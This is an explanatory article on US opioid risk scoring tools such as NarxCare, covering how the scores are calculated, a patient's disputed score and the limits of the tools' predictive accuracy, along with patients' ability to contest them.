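# When automated scores override what patients say: opioid risk scoring and the case for contestability

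## Opioid prescribing, monitoring databases and the patient's word

Opioid risk scores are numbers that software calculates from a patient's prescription or health records to estimate the risk of misuse or overdose. In the United States, doctors and pharmacists often have a score on screen when they decide whether to prescribe or dispense pain medicine. Opioids such as morphine, oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain, but they can cause addiction, and too large a dose can stop a person's breathing. Some patients say that their score was wrong and that clinicians believed the score instead of the patient.

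One of them is Kathryn (her middle name), whose case became widely known through Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). She was a 32-year-old psychology graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere in the body and causes pain and scarring. For years she had taken oral opioids such as Percocet when she needed them. In July 2020 she went to hospital in severe pain, fearing something as dangerous as the life-threatening growth surgeons had once removed from her ovary. Doctors did an ultrasound, admitted her for observation and gave her intravenous opioids.

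On the fourth day a staff member told Kathryn that she would get no more opioids. The woman mentioned high "scores" in Kathryn's chart and said her prescriptions made it obvious that she needed help "that is not pain-related". The hospital discharged Kathryn, still in pain, before she could find out which prescriptions the woman meant. About two weeks later her gynecologist's office wrote to say it would no longer see her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare, which Kathryn had never heard of.

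Kathryn could not see why her scores would be high. Her only other doctor was a psychiatrist. She did take a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining that drug with an opioid raises the risk of overdose. After reading other pain patients' posts online, she thought of her dogs' prescriptions. Bear and Moose were older rescues with severe anxiety, and Moose also had epilepsy. Their vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, some at doses that would be very high for a person. Because an animal's prescriptions go under its owner's name, it looked as if Kathryn was getting many drugs from many prescribers.

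That explanation is Kathryn's own. Appriss, the company that then ran NarxCare, told Wired that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise an owner's scores, and Wired does not say that anyone recalculated her score without the dogs' medicines. Kathryn started trying to clear her record as soon as she understood what had happened. A year after the hospital stay, she was still trying, and her only doctor was the psychiatrist.

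### Why clinicians need the patient's word, and why they check it

An ultrasound can find an ovarian cyst, but it cannot measure how much it hurts. Clinicians learn about pain mainly from self-report, which is what a person says about their own pain, medicine use, history or reasons. A writer in Literary Hub remembers a childhood friend with badly burned hands. The bandages and wincing left no doubt that the friend was in pain, but the writer could not know exactly how it felt. Endometriosis usually has fewer visible signs than burns do.

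Patients also report facts that others can verify, such as which medicines they already get and from whom. Some patients conceal this because they are "doctor shopping" (getting the same kind of drug from several doctors who don't know about one another) or, in some cases, passing the pills on to others. According to *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking*, doctor shopping helped make mass overprescribing possible as US opioid prescriptions rose from 76 million in 1991 to 250 million in 2010. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* puts the number of overdose deaths caused by prescription opioids between 1999 and 2022 at about 280,000. A doctor who never checks what patients report will sometimes prescribe the drug that kills a patient or someone the patient gives it to.

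Since then, the danger has partly shifted from prescribed opioids to street drugs. Wired reports that the amount of opioids prescribed fell by 60 percent between 2011 and 2020, while the rate of overdose deaths at least doubled and many users turned to illegally made fentanyl. *Opioid Dispensing Continues to Decline* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that dispensing kept falling, by an average of 7.6 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, and that deaths from prescription opioids dropped by 20 percent between 2023 and 2024. Pharmacy records do not show fentanyl bought on the street, and medical records have gaps too. *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians, which found that they do not always record the misuse they recognize.

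Long-term opioid treatment can also look like addiction. Someone who takes opioids every day for months will usually become physically dependent, which means the body has adapted to the drug and stopping suddenly brings on withdrawal. Addiction is a pattern of behavior that includes craving, loss of control and continued use despite harm. Doctors diagnose a harmful pattern of this kind as opioid use disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual lists eleven criteria, and a patient who meets two of them within a year qualifies for the diagnosis. Tolerance and withdrawal are on the list, but they do not count in a patient who takes opioids as prescribed under medical supervision. So a person can be dependent on Percocet without having the disorder. Most people who are prescribed opioids never develop it. Wired cites a study of privately insured teenagers and people in their early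 twenties, the ages of highest risk, in which one in 314 of those prescribed opioids went on to have problems with them.

Clinicians compare doses of different opioids in morphine milligram equivalents (MME). A milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 milligrams of morphine, so 20 milligrams of oxycodone a day is 30 MME. A patient with a high daily MME is at greater risk of overdose, but a doctor cannot tell from the MME whether the patient is addicted.

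### From databases to scores

The main tool for checking a patient's account is the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a state database of every controlled medicine dispensed to each patient, open to prescribers and pharmacists. In Iowa, pharmacies must report each sale within one business day, according to the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Iowa Prescription Monitoring Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Ohio's database also serves investigators. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *2024-2025 Biennial Report* lists drug diversion, insurance fraud and inappropriate prescribing among the things the database helps to uncover. A PDMP does not record how, or whether, the patient took the medicines dispensed.

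California set up the first prescription drug monitoring program in 1939, and Michigan followed in 1988, according to *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department*. The early programs kept paper records and mainly supplied reports to law enforcement. Clinicians and pharmacists began to use them around 1990, when the records became electronic, and in 2002 Congress created a grant to help states build more. By 2013 the programs' stated goals included helping prescribers find "undisclosed sources" of controlled drugs, according to *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*. But checking a patient's record was voluntary, and *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* reports that only a small fraction of providers did so.

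States then made the check compulsory. All 50 states and four territories now have a PDMP, and Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, count 48 that require clinicians, pharmacists or both to consult it. *Opioid deprescribing* warns that the checks can strain trust between patient and clinician and leave pain undertreated. They also take time, which created a market for software that shortens them. According to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), Appriss launched a product in 2014 that puts PDMP records into the programs doctors and pharmacists already use. A Tennessee pharmacy cut its look-ups to 15 seconds. The average was five and a half minutes in a study cited in *Improve Behavioral and Physical Health Access and Outcomes for Governments* (2025) by Bamboo Health, as Appriss's health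 business is now called. In Iowa in 2025, pharmacists and their staff made about 2.6 million look-ups through integrated software and fewer than 100,000 through the database's own site.

Risk scoring had begun separately, with questions to the patient. In 2005 Lynn Webster, a pain physician, published the Opioid Risk Tool, a short questionnaire that assigned points to answers about personal and family history of addiction, psychiatric disorders and other known risk factors. One flaw was that a history of sexual abuse added points only for women, because the study Webster relied on had looked only at girls. A later version removed this difference, but some record systems still seem to contain the old one. Webster told Wired that he meant the tool to show which patients needed closer watching and never meant it as grounds for refusing treatment.

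The questionnaire depended on what the patient said. In 2010 James Huizenga, an emergency physician and software developer in Ohio, wrote an algorithm that used PDMP data instead of the patient's answers. It became NarxCare, which the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy owned at first and Appriss acquired in 2014. Doctors who had to read through a long list of prescriptions could now look at a number above the list. In Iowa, the software can place that number in a pharmacy's patient record before anyone opens the full report. The number is convenient, but *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* cautions that it can lead a clinician to react to a label instead of reviewing the data.

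Drug companies helped to spread the new system. Kabella and colleagues searched an archive of internal documents made public through opioid litigation and found 48 relevant ones from 2009 to 2022. In 2014 the pharmacy boards' association and an industry group led by Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer, released a training video for pharmacists subtitled "How to Spot a Doctor Shopper". In January 2017 Virginia's governor announced a $3.1 million grant from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, to link NarxCare and the state's PDMP with electronic health records. Two months later a coalition with ties to the opioid industry met with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and asked it to use its powers over opioid safety to make risk assessment mandatory, under a plan that relied on NarxCare's alerts.

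Kabella and colleagues argue that all this suited the manufacturers because it blamed the crisis on individual patients and careless doctors and drew attention away from the companies' marketing. The money and the lobbying are well documented, but the motive is an interpretation, though a plausible one. The archive is also incomplete, since companies outside the litigation did not have to release anything, and the documents do not show a drug company setting the formula behind the score. When a sponsor stands to gain, that is a reason to test a score independently, but the score could still pass or fail.

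### The tools in use now

NarxCare turns PDMP records into charts, three Narx Scores (for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants) and a separate Overdose Risk Score. The health-record company Epic introduced its own score in 2019, according to Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*. The Epic score uses a patient's medical record to estimate the risk of an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tracked that outcome over 12 months. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the Veterans Health Administration's Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), a model and dashboard that estimates the risk of overdose or suicide-related events and suggests steps to reduce it.

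Published figures for NarxCare's reach range from about 20 states to nearly all of them, because they count different things. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* gives the most direct figure, reporting that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use NarxCare. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of over 20 states. Because pharmacy chains use NarxCare too, a patient may well encounter a score at the pharmacy counter in a state that has not bought it for its own database.

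The higher figures appear to come from misunderstanding what the company was counting. McElfresh and colleagues reported that 44 of the country's 54 PDMPs used NarxCare, but in a press release Bamboo Health (2022) gave 44 as the number of PDMPs it "powers", meaning it supplies the database. Kabella and colleagues put NarxCare in 52 of 54, but in Bamboo Health's 2025 brochure, 52 is the number of states and territories that connect to its network for sharing records across state lines. The company's product page, *NarxCare*, mentions more than a million providers, but these are people who see PDMP information in their own software, with or without a score. Iowa pays for the database and NarxCare separately. Its database platform costs $117,820 in 2026, and NarxCare is an extra $186,000 a year. In February 2026 the program's administrator was still looking for money to keep NarxCare.

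### What a patient can contest

A decision system is contestable if an affected person can challenge its data, inferences or decisions and have them changed. A complaints address does not make a system contestable if complaints never lead to corrections.

A patient who challenges the data disputes the record itself, which may include a prescription that belongs to someone with the same name or a medicine that she never collected. A patient who challenges the inference accepts the record but disputes the risk rating drawn from it. For example, someone with cancer may see five specialists, all correctly listed, and the long list of prescribers is then a sign of illness. A patient who challenges the decision disputes what a clinician did with the rating, such as refusing a prescription or ending treatment. This challenge can succeed even if neither the record nor the score changes.

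The prescriptions for Kathryn's dogs are hard to classify as an error of data or of inference. A pharmacy or a vet did dispense the drugs under her name, so an official who compared the entries with the original prescriptions might find nothing to correct. The error is in treating the drugs as ones she takes. Some states require NarxCare to mark animal prescriptions with a paw print or similar icon, which helps a clinician who reads the list, but Wired found that the marked prescriptions could apparently still affect the owner's scores.

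Even without the dogs' prescriptions, her score might still have been fairly high, because she did take a benzodiazepine along with opioids. She would still have had a case against the decision. In the hospital, a high score was a reason to watch her breathing and adjust the dose. It was not evidence that her pain had stopped or that she was addicted, but the staff member who cut off her medicine treated it as if it were.

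Bamboo Health tells patients who find wrong data to contact the administrator of their state's prescription drug monitoring program. It suggests that patients who are refused a prescription contact their clinician, the same administrator or the state medical board. Patients cannot open NarxCare, but they can ask the state for a copy of the records it uses. Bamboo Health does not name anyone who will hear a challenge to the score itself.

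## How the risk scores are calculated

A patient who wants to challenge a score has to know what went into it. Bamboo Health explains much of this in its guides for clinicians. NarxCare calculates the three Narx Scores by ranking a patient against other patients. It calculates the Overdose Risk Score with a statistical model trained on the records of people who died. The company says both kinds of score use only prescription records, but some critics dispute this.

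### Narx Scores

According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), the first two digits of a Narx Score measure the patient's exposure to a class of drug, compared with everyone else in the state's PDMP. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions for that class. A narcotic score of 504 therefore means four active opioid prescriptions ("narcotic" is NarxCare's word for opioid). Because the last digit is a separate count rather than part of a continuous scale, a patient with a score of 499 has nine active prescriptions, while a patient with 500 has none.

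The software starts with four measures: the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies, the total amount of the drug, and the number of days on which prescriptions overlap. It counts opioids in MME, sedatives in equivalent milligrams of lorazepam, and stimulants in days' supply. All four measures are based on what pharmacies dispensed, so twenty 5-milligram oxycodone tablets add 150 MME whether the patient takes them all in a week or keeps them for bad days.

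NarxCare calculates each count separately for the last 60 days, six months, one year and two years. These periods overlap, so a prescription from last week is included in all four counts, while one from 18 months ago is included only in the two-year count.

The software then uses reference tables drawn from the state's own patients to convert each count to a value from 0 to 99, which is roughly a percentile. In the company's illustration, a patient with 160 MME in the last 60 days gets a 20, one with 1,050 MME gets a 65, and one with 4,800 MME gets a 90. Going from 1,050 to 4,800 MME more than quadruples the dose but adds only 25 points.

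Since the scale is relative, a patient's score depends partly on what other people receive. The same prescriptions could get different scores in two states. Opioid dispensing has also been falling for years, so a patient on an unchanged dose would move up the ranking if the company updated its tables.

### A worked example

Bamboo Health shows how to calculate a narcotic score for a hypothetical patient. In the table below, each arrow points from the raw count to the converted value.

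| Factor | 60 days | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | Average value | Weight | Average × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribers | 6 → 85 | 9 → 76 | 15 → 84 | 15 → 64 | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 4 → 78 | 4 → 56 | 6 → 62 | 6 → 49 | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioids (MME) | 1,640 → 74 | 5,408 → 87 | 7,358 → 88 | 7,364 → 87 | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedatives (lorazepam equivalents) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
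| Overlapping days | 17 → 41 | 55 → 70 | 65 → 64 | 65 → 52 | 57 | 2 | 114 |

The weighted values add up to 504 and the weights add up to 8:

(77 + 61 + 252 + 0 + 114) ÷ 8 = 504 ÷ 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software puts a 2 after the 63, and the narcotic score is 632.

The 63 in a score of 632 is an average of percentiles, although Bamboo Health calls it a percentile score. In the state the company used for its published distribution, 78 percent of scores were 200 or lower and about 1 percent were 600 or higher. A patient with a score of 632 therefore ranks near the very top of the database, well above the 63rd percentile.

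A patient could follow this arithmetic but would have trouble applying it to her own record. In Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024), the sample conversion tables for prescribers and pharmacies match the worked example, but the table for MME does not. Its bottom row lists a value of 26 for "120 or more" over two months, while the example two pages later gives 74 for 1,640 MME. The table may refer to daily doses, but the manual does not label it that way.

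### If the prescribers share a clinic

The patient in the example might explain that all 15 prescribers work at one clinic, where she sees whoever is on duty. If her prescriber average were cut from 77 to an assumed 10, close to the manual's sample table value for a single prescriber, the weighted sum would fall from 504 to 437. Dividing by 8 gives about 55, and with two active prescriptions, the score would be 552. This calculation is an illustration, not one that Bamboo Health has published.

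The drop is small because the number of prescribers carries only one-eighth of the weight. Drug quantity carries half, with three-eighths for opioids and one-eighth for sedatives. The opioid dose alone contributes 252 of the original 504 points, so the patient would still have a two-digit score of about 32 if every other factor were zero.

Her explanation also affects the overlapping days. According to Bamboo Health, prescriptions count as overlapping only if they come from different prescribers, whom the software tells apart by their federal registration numbers. If the clinic counted as one prescriber, the overlap would be zero, the sum 323 and the score 402. The company designed the scale so that patients who get large amounts from one prescriber and one pharmacy score between about 200 and 500, and patients with many sources and frequent overlaps score above 500. Correctly accounting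 for how the clinic is staffed would therefore move this patient out of the top group.

One fact about staffing can affect several items on the same screen. It raises the prescriber count and the overlap, can trigger a separate standard warning for more than five prescribers in a year, and is an input to the first version of the Overdose Risk Score. A clinician who sees all of these may mistake them for independent signs of trouble.

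Bamboo Health knows about this problem. Its guides include a sample case of a 36-year-old man with mild chronic back pain, 17 prescribers in a year and a narcotic score of 671. The company tells clinicians that he may attend a clinic with rotating staff or have to rely on urgent care and emergency departments. But the formula doesn't use that information, so the clinician has to ask him and then discount the score mentally, without any guidance on how much.

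### Narcotic scores without narcotics

Another of Bamboo Health's cases is a 46-year-old woman who takes benzodiazepines for anxiety. Her narcotic score is 30, although no pharmacy has ever dispensed an opioid to her. The company deliberately gives patients who take only sedatives a narcotic score, to warn anyone considering adding an opioid that it would increase the overdose risk. The sedative row in the worked example appears to be how this is done. Patients who take only opioids get a sedative score for the same reason.

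The warning is medically sensible, but the label can mislead. A pharmacist who does not know the rule may see a narcotic score above zero, hear the woman say she has never taken an opioid, and conclude that she is lying. The 2024 manual omits this case, although its worked example still includes the sedative row.

A patient with no controlled prescriptions gets a score of 000. According to NarxCare's help page, the screen also shows 000 when data needed for the calculation are missing, so a clinician cannot tell from the number alone which case applies.

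### The Overdose Risk Score

Narx Scores describe exposure. Bamboo Health built the separate Overdose Risk Score by comparing patients who died of an unintentional overdose with patients who did not. For the first version, it matched more than 5,000 autopsy-confirmed deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, by age and gender, to about 500,000 other patients who had controlled prescriptions in the same years. An earlier company tutorial, *Overdose Risk Score*, describes a study of Ohio deaths from 2014 that tested more than 70 variables from the prescription database.

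The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In general form, with nine inputs:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉))

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as the number of pharmacies used. Each b is a coefficient that sets how much that fact raises or lowers p, which always falls between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the coefficients until the people who died tend to get higher values of p than the people who did not. The company's guides list the inputs and their approximate weights, but not the coefficients or the step that converts p to a score from 000 to 999, so an outsider cannot recompute a patient's score.

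In the 2023 overview, the company announced a second version with different variables and weights and encouraged users to switch. The 2024 manual describes a newer model with ten inputs, which is evidently the same version, though the manual does not call it "version 2". The table lists each version's inputs from heaviest to lightest.

| Order | Version 1 | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Total MME in the last year (about 25–30%) | History of medication for opioid use disorder (30.41%) |
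| 2 | Pharmacies in the last two years | "High-risk" prescriptions in the last year (18.92%) |
| 3 | Total MME in the last two years | Male gender (15.82%) |
| 4 | Prescriptions above 120 MME a day in the last two years | Pharmacies in the last year (10.10%) |
| 5 | Sedative dose in the last two years | Age (from under 1% to 6.28%) |
| 6 | Prescribers in the last two years | Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions (6.05%) |
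| 7 | Sedative dose from more than a year ago (under 1%) | More than six opioid prescriptions in the last year (4.92%) |
| 8 | Total MME from more than a year ago (under 1%) | Opioids overlapping with benzodiazepines (under 1%) |
| 9 | Prescribers in the last 180 days (under 1%) | Days' supply of short-acting opioids (under 1%) |
| 10 | – | Pattern of chronic opioid use, which lowers the score (under 1%) |

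The newer model counts a prescription as high-risk if it is for OxyContin, a fentanyl patch, extended-release morphine, methadone or buprenorphine, or for any opioid above 120 MME a day. It no longer uses the number of prescribers. The patient who gave the one-clinic explanation would have less to dispute in this score, though her Narx Score would not change.

Age and gender now affect the scores a good deal. In an example from Bamboo Health's manual, a 56-year-old man whose only prescription in the past year was for testosterone, which is neither an opioid nor a sedative, has an Overdose Risk Score of 320. The only factors listed for him are his age and gender. A 33-year-old man with four benzodiazepine prescriptions in two years scores 380, which the manual attributes to his age, gender and use of two pharmacies. Middle-aged men die of overdoses more often than most people, but neither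 man could lower the part of his score based on age and gender by changing his behavior or explaining his circumstances.

The percentages the manual gives beside each man's factors are the same general weights listed in the table of inputs. For the man on testosterone, they add up to about 22 percent, and nothing accounts for the rest of his score of 320. These weights describe the model as a whole, so a clinician cannot use them to work out how much each factor contributed to one patient's score.

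It is also unclear where the weight for gender came from. The manual describes the same training data as before, with deaths matched to other patients by age and gender, and its tables list the same number of deaths, 5,247. Matching gives the two groups the same gender mix, so a model trained on them would have no gender difference to learn from. Either the company used other data or an unmatched sample, or the description is left over from the first version.

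A patient may have trouble finding out which version produced her score, which matters because old prescriptions that count in version 1 may not count in the newer model. According to the older tutorial, the score could stay high even after a year without any of the drugs.

Bamboo Health has also changed its account of what the score means. Its 2021 product overview listed the Overdose Risk Score under "predictive risk scores". The company now says the score does not predict whether a patient will overdose and only measures the patient's resemblance to people who did. It still calculates the score with logistic regression and displays it as an Overdose Risk Score.

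### How treatment for addiction raises the score

Buprenorphine is an opioid that eases withdrawal and craving. Doctors prescribe it to treat opioid use disorder, and sometimes pain. In version 1, its dose counts toward total MME like any other opioid's, and buprenorphine can have a high MME value. Four of the nine inputs depend on MME, including the one with the most weight, so starting treatment can raise a patient's risk score. Bamboo Health acknowledges this and asks clinicians to check which prescriptions contributed to the score. The effect has become more common as treatment has spread. Among the people who died, 7 percent had used medication for opioid use disorder in the 2013–2016 data and 23 percent in a second set from 2017–2023.

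In the newer model, a history of treatment has the most weight, and each buprenorphine prescription also counts as high-risk. Together, these two inputs make up about 49 percent of the total weight. Buprenorphine prescribed for pain is exempt from the treatment input but still counts as high-risk.

Taking medication for opioid use disorder may be a sound statistical marker of risk, because people in treatment have, or have had, the disorder and are more likely to die of an overdose than someone who took a few tablets after surgery. But the treatment appears to protect them. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Non-Fatal Drug Overdose Indicator*, a guide for clinicians, links these medicines to fewer overdoses than other treatments and recommends offering them. To justify including the medicines in the score, Bamboo Health cites a study of what happens after patients stop long-term buprenorphine.

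The score compares a patient in treatment with everyone else in the database, but her doctor needs to compare her risk with and without buprenorphine. A doctor who withholds the medicine because of a high score could increase the risk that the score is supposed to measure.

Where a patient gets treatment can also change the score. The newer model counts methadone only if someone reports it to the PDMP. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *OARRS Guidance* (2025) introduced an alert for patients who may have stopped treatment. It covers buprenorphine from pharmacies but not medicines from opioid treatment programs (specialized addiction clinics). Two people with the same illness and the same treatment could therefore have different records.

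### Scores that use medical records

The Epic score and STORM draw on medical records instead. According to McElfresh and colleagues, STORM's developers first tested it on 1,135,601 people, almost every Veterans Health Administration patient with an opioid prescription in 2010. STORM gives risk as a percentage and shows the factors behind it.

A medical record can include diagnoses, hospital stays and earlier overdoses, which a pharmacy record does not. It can also contain different errors. A mistaken diagnosis of opioid use disorder could affect a score that uses the patient's chart, but it would not affect NarxCare's scores. Those would be directly affected by a prescription filed under the wrong person's name in the PDMP. A patient who wants a correction first has to find out which software produced the score and which record it used.

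### What NarxCare does not receive

NarxCare does not receive the patient's diagnosis, so its formulas score patients with cancer, endometriosis or a sprained back the same way if their prescriptions are the same. It has no data on patients' pain or ability to function, such as whether they can work, sleep or climb stairs with and without the medicine. It also does not record why a patient changed doctors or pharmacies.

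The missing information can make the score too low as well as too high. Bamboo Health says the data leave out several things that may affect a patient's risk, including mental illness, substance use disorders, lung, liver and kidney disease, and earlier overdoses. Ohio emergency departments have reported non-fatal overdoses to the state's database since December 2024, but clinicians see them in a separate indicator that does not change the Overdose Risk Score. The indicator misses overdoses treated in Ohio hospitals before April 8, 2024, and those of people who refused to go to a hospital. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy therefore tells clinicians to keep asking patients about past overdoses, and a patient's answer could be the only sign that a score is too low.

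### The dispute over criminal and trauma records

Some critics believe NarxCare uses far more than prescription data. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva writes in *Dosing Discrimination* that Bamboo Health concedes gathering information from health records, court records, and criminal and sexual trauma histories to refine its algorithms. She also names payment method and distance traveled for care as likely risk indicators. If she is right, a woman who reported a rape could have more trouble filling a prescription because she reported it.

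Bamboo Health denies this. In the 2023 overview, it says the Overdose Risk Score uses no data from outside the PDMP. In its current answers to common questions, it says that no part of NarxCare has ever contained criminal history, medical claims, sexual assault history or health-record data, and that its scores do not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. The Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare* gives patients a similar account of the Narx Scores, describing the risk factors as all contained in PDMP data.

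There were grounds for the suspicion. In the older tutorial, *Overdose Risk Score*, the company wrote that the score was "currently" based on prescription data and that it would adapt the score as other data became available. A sister business, Appriss Insights, supplied criminal justice information until its sale in 2021. Sexual abuse was a scored item in the Opioid Risk Tool, a separate questionnaire by Lynn Webster, and some people may have confused that tool with the company's score. The company also used outside death records to train its model.

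Based on the published evidence, the company is probably right about the scores now in use. Every listed input to both versions of the Overdose Risk Score is something a pharmacy could report. A stated plan to add other data does not show that anyone added it. But the lists come from the vendor, and only an independent inspection of the software could confirm them.

Much of Oliva's argument holds even if the score does not use criminal records. She objects that risk indicators penalize people who are poor, uninsured or far from a doctor and cannot always see the same one. The company says the Narx Score includes the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies a patient uses. A patient who suspects that an old assault report raised her score is probably mistaken, and would do better to start by checking the prescriptions listed under her name.

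## What a high score says about one patient

A clinician can be wrong to act on a score even when it was calculated correctly from accurate prescription records. Most people with a high score never overdose, because overdose is rare even among people who take opioids. Bamboo Health's headline accuracy figure for the Overdose Risk Score doesn't account for how rare overdose is.

### Measuring a flag

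A score becomes a flag when someone picks a cut-off and treats every patient above it as high risk. Researchers can then compare the flags with what happened to the patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. A tool for predicting overdose death with a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 81 percent flags 57 of every 100 people who die of an overdose and 19 of every 100 who do not.

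A doctor with a flagged patient in front of her needs a different number, since she does not know yet whether this patient will die. She needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have or go on to have the outcome. Machine-learning papers call it precision. It depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

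The top of the fraction is the number of people the tool flags correctly, and the bottom is the number it flags in total. When an outcome is rare, almost everyone is without it, so even a modest rate of false flags among them can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a flag without using the base rate. It is the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), or how many times as often a flag occurs in people with the outcome as in people without it. Multiplying the odds of the outcome before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In the example, the ratio is 0.57 ÷ 0.19 = 3, so a flag triples the odds.

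### The company's 75 percent

The example uses the sensitivity and specificity that Bamboo Health published for version 1 of the Overdose Risk Score. The company also reported a precision of 75 percent. With those figures, the formula gives 75 percent only if half the people tested died of an overdose. The table applies the same score to 10,000 people at two base rates.

| | Half die of overdose | 1 percent die of overdose |
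| --- | --- | --- |
| People who die | 5,000 | 100 |
| Flagged among them | 2,850 | 57 |
| People who do not die | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Flagged among them | 950 | 1,881 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 2.9% |

Bamboo Health does not say where the 50 percent came from. Its data had about 100 other patients for every person who died, a base rate of 1 percent. It probably calculated the statistics on a sample with equal numbers of patients who died and patients who did not, a common practice when an outcome is rare. That is a reasonable way to compare two models, but a pharmacist who reads "75 percent" could easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged customer will die. The company adds to the confusion by calling precision the "true positive rate," which is another name for sensitivity.

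Even 1 percent is probably too high an estimate for everyday use, because the company chose how many comparison patients to include for each death. *Assessing opioid overdose risk* (Tseregounis and Henry, 2021) reviewed 12 US models for predicting opioid overdose. In the studies that included anyone with an opioid prescription, 0.05 to 0.49 percent of patients had the overdose outcome, which in most of the studies included nonfatal overdoses. At those base rates, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3 has a positive predictive value of about 0.15 to 1.5 percent.

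The company does not state its cut-off either, but it lists deaths by score band, which gives a range. Flagging everyone at 200 or above would have included 79 percent of the patients who died, and flagging everyone at 300 or above would have included 47 percent. The cut-off that produced the 57 percent figure must therefore lie between 200 and 300. So the published accuracy figures apply to a flag that includes many patients with scores in the 200s and 300s, scores that few clinicians would find alarming.

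A score of 650 is stronger evidence. In the company's 2013–2016 data, 16 percent of the people who died had scores of 500 or more, compared with 1.8 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of almost 9. Bamboo Health also reports that the odds of overdose death were 29 times higher for patients scoring 800 or above than for those below 200. But six out of seven patients in that top group (192 of 224) had not died of an overdose, even though the data contained an inflated share of deaths.

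### Newer deaths and a weaker signal

Bamboo Health later tested version 1 on about 400 patients who died and 32,000 who did not, from a different state, using records from 2017 to 2023. The score flagged 63 percent of the patients who died (its sensitivity) and 59 percent of those who did not (a specificity of 41 percent). That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which makes a flag nearly useless to a clinician. The company reported a precision of 52 percent, again assuming that half the patients had died. Under that assumption, flagging patients at random would have achieved 50 percent.

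That result is partly due to a very low cut-off. The score bands imply that it was below 200, and most people scored above that, both among those who died and among those who didn't. The same data are more favorable to the company at 500 and above. About 35 of the 400 people who died scored that high (8.75 percent), compared with about 800 of the 32,000 others (2.5 percent), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The number of deaths is small, but the company's confidence intervals for these bands make it unlikely that the difference is due to chance.

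So a score above 500 still indicated a higher risk of death, though much less strongly than in the older data. Compared with patients below 200, patients in the 500s had 4.4 times the odds of death, and so did those at 600 and over. The odds hardly differed among patients in the 200s, 300s and 400s. A low score gave little reassurance, since 365 of the 400 people who died had scores under 500, and 210 of them had scores under 200.

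Bamboo Health points out that the sample was small, that more patients were taking buprenorphine, and that illicit opioids had become a much larger cause of death. The last point is convincing, and it applies to any tool that uses only pharmacy records. The company says tests confirmed that version 2 performs better, but its 2023 overview gives no figures for that version.

Outside evidence on the Overdose Risk Score is thin. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies, all with small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In these, the score was somewhat predictive of opioid-related outcomes, about as good as simpler "red flag" rules. Nobody had published how well it performed by race, sex, age or insurance. Performance could differ between these groups, because the developers of STORM found that their own model performed worse for veterans who were older, non-white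 or female. McElfresh and colleagues also found no study of whether patients fared better or worse when clinicians used the score.

### An attempt to rebuild the score

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct version 1 from the company's published list of inputs. They had no records of overdose deaths, so they used other outcomes. In California's PDMP, they trained models to identify patients who received medication for opioid use disorder, as a stand-in for the disorder. In a national insurance claims database, they used diagnosis codes for opioid-related adverse events.

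The researchers started with logistic regression, the company's method, then tried random forests, boosted decision trees and several neural networks. They also added information such as payment type and the income and education levels of the patient's neighborhood. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, far below the company's 0.75.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used inputs or data processing it did not disclose, or that there may have been data leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into the data used to predict it. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right, and that differences in data and outcomes limit the comparison.

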